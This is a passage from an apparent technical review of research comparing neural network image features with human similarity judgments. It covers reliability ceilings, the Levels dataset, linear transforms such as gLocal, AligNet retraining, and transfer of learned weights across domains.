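People also agree much more on some sets in the 2018 study than on others. The table compares Peterson and colleagues' reliability figures with VGG's raw scores.

| Set | Human reliability | Raw R² | Raw R² as a share of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
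| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 64% |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 61% |
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 53% |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 29% |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 44% |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 47% |

Allowing for reliability closes much of the gap between animals and fruits. VGG explains more than twice as much of the variation for animals as for fruits, but only about a third more once we divide by how well people agree. Furniture remains far behind everything else. The mixed set is still in the middle, close to the single-domain average of 49%.

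The percentages are rough because the journal article gives no method for the reliability figures. Those figures can't be strict ceilings, since VGG's reweighted scores for furniture and "various" are slightly above them. Peterson and colleagues may have used the common method of splitting the ten ratings of each pair into two groups of five and correlating the averages, which would explain this. Their figures would then be for averages of five ratings, which are less reliable than averages of ten. The standard correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, turns a reliability of ρ into 2ρ/(1 + ρ). It would raise fruits from 0.57 to 0.73, furniture from 0.65 to 0.79 and animals from 0.90 to 0.95. VGG's raw features would then reach 61% of the ceiling for animals, 37% for fruits and 24% for furniture.

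Low reliability may itself result from a narrow range. Suppose that the published figures give the share of variation that isn't noise, and that raters are equally noisy about animals and fruits. Noise is then 10% of the variation for animals and 43% for fruits, so the total variation in the fruit ratings is 0.10/0.43 = 0.23 times that in the animal ratings. VGG leaves 42% of the animal variation unexplained. It leaves 73% of the fruit variation unexplained, which equals 0.73 × 0.23 = 0.17 of the animal variation. Its typical error on a pair of fruits would therefore be about two thirds as large as on a pair of animals (the square root of 0.17/0.42), even though its R² for fruits is less than half as high. By the same calculation, its typical error for furniture would be about three quarters as large as for animals.

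On these assumptions, VGG is closer to people on fruit and furniture than on animals, and R² is low because there is little variation to predict. But the assumption of equal noise could easily be wrong, since people may disagree about vegetables because they don't know what some of them are. The spread of the ratings would settle this, but Peterson and colleagues don't report it.

### Labels and written descriptions of the same photographs

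If fruits are hard to predict because of the ratings, methods that don't use image classifiers should also predict them poorly. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022) tested three such methods on the same six sets.

The crudest method used only a label for each photograph, such as "leopard" or "recliner", and treated two photographs as similar if their labels matched and dissimilar otherwise. The second replaced each label with its list of numbers in ConceptNet Numberbatch, a word embedding built partly from a database of common-sense relations, so that a leopard could be close to a tiger. For the third, 328 people described the photographs in their own words, giving about fifteen descriptions per photograph. Marjieh and colleagues then used the language model BERT to turn the descriptions into lists of numbers, which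 they averaged. The table gives each method's R² before any fitting.

| Method | Animals | Automobiles | Fruits | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG features | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Same label or not | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Word embedding of the label | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| BERT on descriptions | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

(Their paper prints VGG's raw scores for the other three sets under the wrong headings, so these three columns are the safest to compare.)

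All four methods did worst on fruits, including the one that starts from people's own descriptions. This suggests that the fruit ratings are a large part of the problem. BERT had a much lower average than VGG, and fitted weights improved all three language methods.

The most surprising result is for automobiles, where knowing only whether two photographs have the same label explains 69% of the variation, more than VGG's 4,096 features do. Pairs with the same label are a small minority, so people must have rated them far above the rest. A model can therefore score high on this set almost entirely by recognizing two trains or two bicycles, with hardly any information about whether a train is more like a tank or a boat. VGG's 0.51 for automobiles may reflect little more than this ability to match labels, although it looked like a success for a single domain.

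Marjieh and colleagues also looked at the pairs on which VGG and the word embedding disagreed most. They suggest that people compare unfamiliar objects by how they look and familiar ones by what they are. The idea rests on a few examples, but it would help explain the low agreement about vegetables. Some of the vegetables were so obscure that the researchers had to find substitute names for the embedding (tatsoi became "spoon mustard"). Someone who recognises tatsoi may judge its similarity to other vegetables quite differently from someone who sees only green leaves.

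### Comparisons at three levels

Unlike the 2018 sets, the Levels dataset was meant to separate broad comparisons from narrow ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues published it with their paper in *Nature* in November 2025. It has three kinds of odd-one-out trials: fine-grained trials with three photographs from one ImageNet class, coarse-grained trials with three different categories, and class-boundary trials with two pictures from one category and one from another.

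Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped ImageNet's thousand classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those, because ImageNet has so many classes of dogs and birds that random sampling would have filled the trials with them. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473, excluding those who failed too many easy check trials, ran out of time too often or didn't finish. Each person judged 330 triplets, with five people per triplet.

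People found the class-boundary trials easy, answering in about two seconds and agreeing with the majority of the others 89.2% of the time. The other two types took just over three seconds. Agreement was 65.9% on fine-grained trials and 61.9% on coarse-grained trials, which involved comparisons across kinds and took the longest.

The table shows how often each network's raw similarities picked the same image as the majority of people. Guessing would match the majority 33% of the time. The ViT models are vision transformers in three sizes, trained to assign ImageNet labels. CapPa learned by writing captions for images and SigLIP by matching images with text. The DINO models learned from images without labels.

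| Network | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smallest) | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L (largest) | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Human agreement | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

All seven networks did better on fine-grained trials than on coarse-grained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if poor fit were special to narrow comparisons. DINOv1 came within three points of human agreement on fine-grained trials but fell more than nine points short on coarse-grained ones.

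Part of this difference arises because people agree more with each other on fine-grained trials. But six of the seven networks still do better on these trials when we measure how much of the distance from guessing to human agreement each network covers. The exception is DINOv2, which covers 84% of the distance on coarse-grained trials and 75% on fine-grained ones. Most of the older classifiers also do better on fine-grained trials. VGG-16, a close relative of the network used for the 2018 scores, picked the majority's answer on 40.2% of coarse-grained trials and 50.0% of fine-grained ones.

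ViT-L is the clearest case. It was the best of the seven networks at picking out the image from a different class when the other two shared a class, but barely better than guessing when all three came from different classes. That makes sense for a network trained on ImageNet's labels, which don't indicate which classes are alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ViT-B represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, apparently because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

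If narrow labels are the cause, networks trained on fewer categories might do better on coarse-grained trials. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four older designs trained on Ecoset, which has about as many photographs as ImageNet but only 565 categories. Three of the four did better on coarse-grained trials than the same design trained on ImageNet. Inception v3, for example, scored 45.9% when trained on Ecoset and 36.1% when trained on ImageNet. The paper describes the Ecoset networks as worse in most settings, but they did better in six of the twelve comparisons it reports. Because the two collections also differ in which categories they contain, these results are only weak evidence that narrow labels are the cause.

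The class-boundary results show that networks match people well when the task is to tell one kind from another, which may be why someone would think that they match people across kinds. Comparing several different kinds is a separate task, which most of the 2018 ratings required. A gorilla, a parrot and a frog would make a coarse-grained trial in Levels, although all three belong in Peterson and colleagues' animal set. The weak coarse-grained results are therefore consistent with the divisions missing from the map of VGG's raw animal similarities. Levels has no separate category for domains as broad as animals.

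### Newer networks on the 2018 photographs

Muttenthaler and colleagues also scored the same seven networks on Peterson and colleagues' six sets, so single domains can be compared directly with a mixed set. The figures are rank correlations between raw similarities and human ratings.

| Network | Average of five single domains | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
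| ViT-L | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| CapPa | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| DINOv1 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| DINOv2 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Five of the seven networks matched people better within single domains than on the mixed set. Restricted range should lower the scores within single domains, so this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the poor fit is special to them. On two other collections of mixed objects, which people had arranged on a screen, the same networks had raw rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.49.

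Larger networks did no better. The biggest of the three classifiers scored lower than the smallest on both the single domains and the mixed set, although it did slightly better on the class-boundary trials in Levels. These results don't support the idea that stronger learning systems arrive at more human-like similarities, at least for networks trained on ImageNet labels.

These scores also look worse than VGG's from 2018. VGG's raw R² values correspond to an average correlation of about 0.59 over the single domains, and none of the newer networks reaches 0.5. Much of the difference may come from the choice of score, because the newer scores are rank correlations, which give no extra weight to the few pairs that people rate very highly. Suppose 3% of the pairs in a set contain two items of the same kind, and people rate all of these above every other pair. A method that only separates same-kind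 pairs from the rest can't have a rank correlation above 0.30, although its ordinary correlation could be over 0.8. Pairs like these could account for a good part of VGG's 2018 scores.

The choice of layer may also have lowered the newer networks' scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues took features from at or near the end of each network, where older classifiers match people best. But *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, which tested networks on another narrow domain, found that the best layer varied markedly between networks. It was always the final layer in convolutional networks (the family that includes VGG), but a middle layer in vision transformers trained on pictures and text. SigLIP is one of these transformers, so an earlier layer may match people better than its raw score of 0.33 suggests. The same study found networks of various designs and sizes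 that matched people well, so a narrow domain doesn't guarantee a poor fit.

### Models that combine images and language

Vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in words, so researchers can ask them which image is the odd one out. Their answers don't come from comparing features directly, so they aren't raw similarities in the sense used so far, but researchers haven't fitted them to the ratings in question either.

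Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the Levels trials to two Google models, both since superseded. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the majority of people on 55.0% of coarse-grained trials and 58.8% of fine-grained ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on both, within a point of human agreement on the coarse-grained trials but more than four points below it on the fine-grained ones. Training on language seems to help most with comparisons between different kinds, where the image classifiers were weakest. But it is hard to tell which part of the training made the difference from two models made by one company.

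Text can also help when the model comparing the pictures works only from captions. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used similarity judgments from eight people who had arranged 100 photographs of everyday scenes on a screen. They had vision-language models caption each photograph, then passed the captions to language models trained only on text. The language models' representations of the best captions matched the human arrangements better than the features of any vision network they tried, including versions of ResNet-50 and ViT trained with labels, with captions and with neither. The photographs showed many kinds of scenes, so a narrow domain can't explain the vision networks' poorer match. The captions came from models given the same photographs, so the relevant information was available to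 a network even where raw visual features gave it too little weight.

The most thorough test of vision-language models within a single domain uses rocks. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs, showing thirty types of rock, on a scale from 1 to 9. They compared these ratings with human ratings, and also compared the raw features of CLIP models and ordinary image classifiers with the human ratings.

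When Sanders and colleagues averaged the ratings by rock type, most of the models agreed strongly with people. The vision-language models did best, followed by CLIP and then the classifiers. Every model agreed only modestly with people on individual pairs of photographs, which Sanders and colleagues think is probably because most pairs had just one or two ratings. If 30% of the variation in such ratings reflected real differences in similarity, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only √0.3, or about 0.55. Averaging by type combines 144 pairs for each comparison between two types, which removes most of the noise. It also removes every difference between rocks of the same type, so the strong agreement doesn't show how well the models compare two pieces of granite.

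Colour was a weakness for some models. Sanders and colleagues turned each model's similarities into a map with eight dimensions and rotated it to fit the human one. The maps from all the model families recovered lightness, grain size and shininess well, but the correlation with the human red–green dimension was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.009 for the ResNet-50 classifier. A low correlation doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because GPT-4o's correlation for red–green rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when its map had ten dimensions instead of eight.

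Sanders and colleagues also tested the models against an earlier experiment, in which people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten types and their mistakes showed which rocks they confused. The researchers fed each map into a model of categorisation that co-author Nosofsky had built on his account of similarity. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the map from human similarity ratings did. At least for these two models, then, noise in the human ratings is probably much of the reason that agreement on individual pairs was only modest.

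## Whether learned weights carry over to new images and domains

The reweighted features predicted similarity judgments for held-out pairs well, but the photographs in those pairs had also appeared in other pairs used for fitting. The weights should also work on photographs not used for fitting if they capture how people compare animals, but should fail if they mostly capture which of these 120 photographs people found similar.

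Applying the learned weights to a new domain is a harder test but a less decisive one, because under the attention account, weights learned from fruits could be correct for fruits but useless for vehicles.

### New photographs from the same domain

Peterson and colleagues (2018) ran a control in which no photograph was used for both fitting and testing. For animals, reweighting raised R² by 0.16 on these held-out images, which is 62% of the 0.26 gain on held-out pairs. The last column of the table gives this percentage.

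| Set | Raw R² | Held-out pairs | Held-out images | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 35% |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 32% |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 33% |

The reweighted similarities matched human judgments better than the raw ones on every set, so the weights do partly carry over to new photographs. But on average only about 39% of the gain remained, and for automobiles the R² rose by just 0.07.

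On held-out images, furniture reaches about half of its reliability figure, level with fruits and vegetables, while animals still reach 82% of theirs. The furniture result casts doubt on the idea that VGG's features suited the furniture ratings and only needed the right weights, as the large gain on held-out pairs had suggested.

Part of the lost gain may have come from coincidences in the photographs, like the blue water behind marine animals in the earlier example. If several recliners stood against pale walls, giving more weight to pale backgrounds would improve predictions for held-out pairs of those recliners but not for a new recliner in a dark room.

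Some of the loss may come from having less data. If Peterson and colleagues set aside a sixth of the photographs at a time, they would have to discard the 2,000 pairs that combine a fitting photograph with a test photograph. The 100 remaining photographs would make 4,950 pairs for fitting, compared with about 5,950 in the original test. Having a sixth fewer pairs seems unlikely to explain a drop from 0.67 to 0.35, but a much larger set of furniture photographs might produce weights that carry over better.

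Each set has several photographs of each kind, so when a test image shows a zebra, the images used for fitting will usually include other zebras. The held-out-image scores therefore measure how well the weights work on new photographs of familiar kinds. Scores may be lower for kinds that were absent from the fitting images.

Jha and colleagues' 64-dimensional transform, which can combine features, scored lower on held-out photographs than one weight per feature did for animals, furniture, fruits and vegetables. The procedures differed in other ways, but the results give no evidence that combinations of VGG features capture the furniture concepts that reweighting misses. With only 120 photographs per set, though, a more flexible method may not have enough data to find such combinations.

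### Weights from one domain tested on another

Peterson and colleagues also applied the weights from each set to the other five. In the table, each row is the set the weights came from, and each column is the set they were used to predict.

| Weights from | Animals | Automobiles | Fruits | Furniture | Vegetables | Various |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | – | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
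| Automobiles | 0.36 | – | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Fruits | 0.14 | 0.25 | – | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Furniture | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | – | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Vegetables | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | – | 0.08 |
| Various | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | – |
| No weights (raw) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

All thirty transfers did worse than using no weights at all. They average 0.14, compared with 0.37 for raw similarity.

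How closely the domains were related also made little difference. The fruit weights explained only 14% of the variation for vegetables, and the vegetable weights only 10% for fruits, although people presumably compare items in both domains by colour, shape and how they eat them. The fruit weights did better on automobiles than on vegetables.

Peterson and colleagues expected poor transfer, because each domain provides information about only a small part of VGG's features. The ridge penalty makes this worse, because it pulls every weight towards zero. If the feature products were unrelated to one another and all on the same scale, the weight on feature k would be

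w_k = b_k n / (n + λ)

where n is the number of pairs and b_k is the weight that ordinary regression would give. A feature for wheels predicts nothing about fruits, so b_k is close to zero and so is w_k. When the same weights are applied to vehicles, the wheels hardly count. Raw similarity at least gives them the same weight as everything else.

The poor transfer is therefore weak evidence about which concepts VGG represents. It does show that weights learned from one domain don't correct VGG's weighting of features in general. It also makes it harder to interpret individual weights as human attention, since the two most similar domains should then have shared many of them.

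### One set of weights for all six domains

A single set of weights works much better when it is fitted to every domain. When Peterson and colleagues fitted one set to the ratings from all six domains at once, R² rose from 0.30 for the raw features to 0.60. That is not far below the average of 0.68 for separate weights on held-out pairs, but the two figures may not be comparable. The pooled calculation must differ in some way, because its raw score of 0.30 is below the 0.37 average of the six separate raw scores.

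A single compromise set of weights should do badly if people's attention shifts completely from one domain to the next. The pooled result can still fit the attention account, because one list of 4,096 weights could hold the right emphasis for several domains at once. For example, a large weight on a wheel feature has little effect on predicted similarities among fruits if that feature barely varies there. This works only if the features keep their natural differences in scale between domains. Standardising each domain's features separately, as Peterson and colleagues apparently did for the single-domain scores, would remove those differences.

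They then left out each of the six sets in turn, fitted the weights to the other five, and reported an R² for the set left out. The R² was 0.53 for animals, 0.57 for automobiles, 0.59 for "various", 0.62 for furniture, and 0.63 each for fruits and vegetables. Taken at face value, these figures would be excellent evidence that the weights carry over to new domains.

However, the figures are hard to believe. The 0.63 for fruits is higher than both the 0.53 that Peterson and colleagues got by fitting weights to the fruit ratings themselves and the reliability of 0.57. No single domain's weights had explained more than 11% of the variation for fruits. The preprint contains the same numbers, so this is not a printing error in the journal.

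The order of the scores is also suspicious. Apart from the tie, it is the reverse of the order on held-out pairs, with animals at the bottom. We would expect this if each score measured the fit to the five remaining sets, because removing the easiest set would lower the score for the rest. The six scores also average 0.60, the same as the pooled fit. This explanation is a guess, but the scores shouldn't count as evidence for or against transfer unless someone recomputes them.

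### Learning groups of new photographs

The earlier experiment, in which people more easily learned groups based on reweighted similarities, also used new photographs. Peterson and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort another 120 photographs from each domain into two, three or four groups, with and without the weights learned from the first set. Groups that better match people's sense of similarity should be easier to learn.

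The 2,880 participants, 40 in each of 72 conditions, learned the groups by trial and error. They saw the photographs one at a time, pressed a key to guess the group, and found out whether they were right.

The advantage of the groups based on reweighted VGG similarities was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The published statistics imply that reweighting explains about 4.5% of the variation in performance not explained by the other experimental factors, while the number of groups explains about 47% on the same measure. The advantage also differed between domains.

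In the same experiment, reweighting HOG and SIFT, the older hand-designed features, made the new groups harder to learn. This is the expected result if the weights had fit coincidences in the first set of photographs. VGG's weights did not fail this way, which makes their small benefit more convincing.

The groups could differ in ways unrelated to similarity, though, such as size, which Peterson and colleagues don't report. If one version put most of the photographs into a single group, people could do fairly well by pressing the same key every time. The new photographs came from the same six domains, so the experiment is further evidence that the weights carry over to new photographs, but it doesn't test whether they carry over to new domains.

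### Transforms learned from broad comparisons

The 2018 weights had to be learned from 120 photographs at a time. By 2023, the THINGS collection had grown to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people. Researchers could use these choices to learn full linear transforms, then test the transforms on the 2018 photographs without using any of the 2018 ratings.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. They began with what they call a naive transform, which maximises agreement with the human choices and penalises large weights. They compared it with one they named gLocal, which looks for the matrix W that minimises

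(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global is low when the transformed features predict people's choices, and L_local is low when each image keeps roughly the same neighbours as before. The last term pulls W towards w̄I, a matrix that scales every feature by the same weight w̄ without mixing them. Unlike the ridge penalty, this term leaves a feature roughly as it was unless changing it helps predict the human choices.

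The researchers applied both transforms to three CLIP networks. On Peterson and colleagues' ratings, apparently those for the mixed set, the raw rank correlations were between 0.26 and 0.36. The gLocal transform raised them to between 0.66 and 0.71, and the naive transform did about as well. The photographs, people and task all differed from those used to fit the transforms. This suggests that a transform learned from human choices can carry over very well for comparisons between different kinds of things.

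But the two transforms differed greatly in how they affected the networks' other abilities. In one of the larger CLIP networks, only 12% of images kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transform, compared with 76% after gLocal. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained new classifiers on five examples per category. For the same type of network, average accuracy was 67.7% with the original features, 47.6% after the naive transform and 69.9% after gLocal. The rank correlation with the 2018 ratings was 0.69 after either transform. A transform can therefore produce a good match to human similarity judgments while seriously damaging distinctions that the judgments didn't involve.

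The results so far concern mixed sets. In the study that introduced the Levels dataset, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested a similar transform within single domains. This version dropped the neighbour term but kept the pull towards equal weights. It was trained to match the estimated probability of each human answer instead of the answer itself, so the network's probabilities should be nearly even when people are closely divided. The table gives rank correlations with the 2018 ratings.

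| Network | Mixed set, raw | Mixed set, transformed | Single domains, raw | Single domains, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ViT-L | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| CapPa | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| SigLIP | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DINOv1 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| DINOv2 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Every network improved on the mixed set, by 0.22 on average, but the average gain within single domains was only 0.01. There, SigLIP and CapPa, which were both trained on images paired with text, improved noticeably, while the other five networks stayed about the same or got worse.

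The attention account explains this well, because the features people attend to when they compare different kinds of object in a THINGS trial should be poor predictors of how they compare two fruits. But the gains for SigLIP and CapPa suggest that some of those features are still useful.

On the mixed set, the networks still performed unequally after fitting, as in the 2022 study of odd-one-out choices. The three ViT classifiers, which were trained on labels, ended far behind SigLIP. The 2023 study similarly suggests that networks trained on pictures and text already represent the concepts people use to organise objects, and that networks trained on ImageNet may not.

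DINOv1 has the same design and size as ViT-B and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, but without their labels. With the transform, DINOv1 reached 0.63 on the mixed set and ViT-B only 0.28, so the photographs can't be the whole problem. Training on a thousand narrow labels may discard information about broad categories, or leave it in a form that a linear transform can't use. The pull towards equal weights may also have limited ViT-B's improvement, if its features needed an unusually large change.

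### Retraining the network on simulated human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues then retrained the networks themselves, using a method they call AligNet. They first fitted a linear transform to the THINGS choices for a large version of SigLIP, which raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 67%. They then used this transformed network as a teacher to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters, from which they drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.

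The teacher's similarities gave a probability for each possible answer to a triplet. The researchers trained the seven other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, and penalized each student for moving too far from its original connection weights. AligNet therefore turns a limited set of human choices into as many simulated ones as the training needs.

They also ran a control in which the students copied the same large SigLIP network without the transform fitted to human choices. The table gives the average scores of the seven students. The first two columns are rank correlations with the 2018 ratings, and the last two are agreement with the majority on Levels.

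| Version of the networks | 2018 mixed set | 2018 single domains | Levels, coarse-grained | Levels, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.28 | 0.35 | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| Linear transform | 0.50 | 0.36 | 55.4% | 50.4% |
| Copying SigLIP without human choices | 0.43 | 0.44 | 54.7% | 57.6% |
| AligNet | 0.70 | 0.47 | 67.5% | 60.7% |

AligNet brought all seven networks to similar scores on the mixed set, between 0.66 and 0.71. On the coarse-grained trials in Levels, the networks agreed with the majority more often than individual people do. Gains within single domains were smaller, with final scores between 0.45 and 0.52.

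In the control, copying SigLIP without any human choices raised ViT-B's single-domain score from 0.23 to 0.42, and AligNet reached only 0.45. Across the seven networks, copying alone produced about 71% of AligNet's gain within single domains but only 36% of its gain on the mixed set. The human choices made a large difference to comparisons between kinds but a fairly small one to comparisons within a kind.

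A network's raw match to people within single domains can nearly double without training on human similarity judgments, which supports the view that raw similarity is a poor test. The improvement still reflects some human influence, because the teacher, SigLIP, learned from text that people wrote. The form of the training may matter as much as the teacher. A student trained to separate clusters in ten million triplets will probably give more of its variance to the differences between those clusters, and raw similarity depends heavily on how the variance is divided.

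AligNet's effect also varied between domains, which the single-domain averages don't show. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that it clearly helped with animals and automobiles, but saw no apparent difference between the versions for fruits, furniture and vegetables. They suggest this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and vehicles. Another possible reason is that the animal and automobile sets are so varied. A frog and a gorilla, or a bicycle and an aeroplane, differ more broadly than two chairs do, and a model could learn such broad differences from people's choices about THINGS objects.

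AligNet retrains the networks, which can create features that weren't there before, so its success doesn't show that the networks already had human concepts. On the coarse-grained trials, ViT-L had the lowest raw score of the seven networks and the highest after AligNet, although the linear transform had raised its score only from 35.5% to 41.8%.

A network that started from random connection weights is an even clearer case. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested it on BREEDS, a benchmark in which a classifier learns a broad category from some of its members, such as Dalmatians for dogs, and then must recognise others, such as poodles. After AligNet training, the random network did as well as the pretrained ones on two of the four BREEDS tests and slightly worse on the other two. Because the network had no concepts before AligNet training, the training must have supplied them rather than revealed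 existing ones.

### Learning from a few examples

If adjusting a network makes it more human-like in general, its features should also predict human behaviour in tasks other than judging similarity. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. In one task, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. In the other, 82 people tried to choose the more valuable of two objects. The correct choice depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related an object was, which people had to learn from feedback. No image appeared twice.

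Demircan and colleagues tested 86 networks. For each one, they trained a simple linear model on the features of the images a person had already seen, then used the model's prediction for the next image to predict the person's choice. Nearly all the networks predicted choices better than chance, and CLIP networks did best.

They also compared networks adjusted to be more human-like with unadjusted versions. Besides gLocal, they tested DreamSim, which fine-tunes networks on human similarity judgments of synthetic images, and Harmonization, which trains networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important. The gLocal and Harmonization networks got more answers right on average, but none of the three methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse.

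gLocal improved the match to people for only some of the networks, even though the conditions favoured it. Its transform came from human judgments of THINGS images, and both learning tasks used THINGS images and dimensions derived from such judgments.

Demircan and colleagues also checked whether networks that better match people's similarity judgments are better at predicting their learning. Across networks, the rank correlation between how well they predicted learning and how well they matched the 2018 similarity ratings was only 0.35. For the THINGS odd-one-out task, the correlation was 0.54 before fitting a linear transform and 0.61 after.

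These modest correlations make sense because the linear model in the learning test learns its own weights for the features, so it can compensate for many differences in emphasis that would lower a raw similarity score. A transform like gLocal can still help when there are few examples, because features with large values are easier to learn from. But with a few dozen trials of feedback, if the linear model can already read "metallic" or "animal" from a network's features, increasing the weight of that property beforehand may help little.
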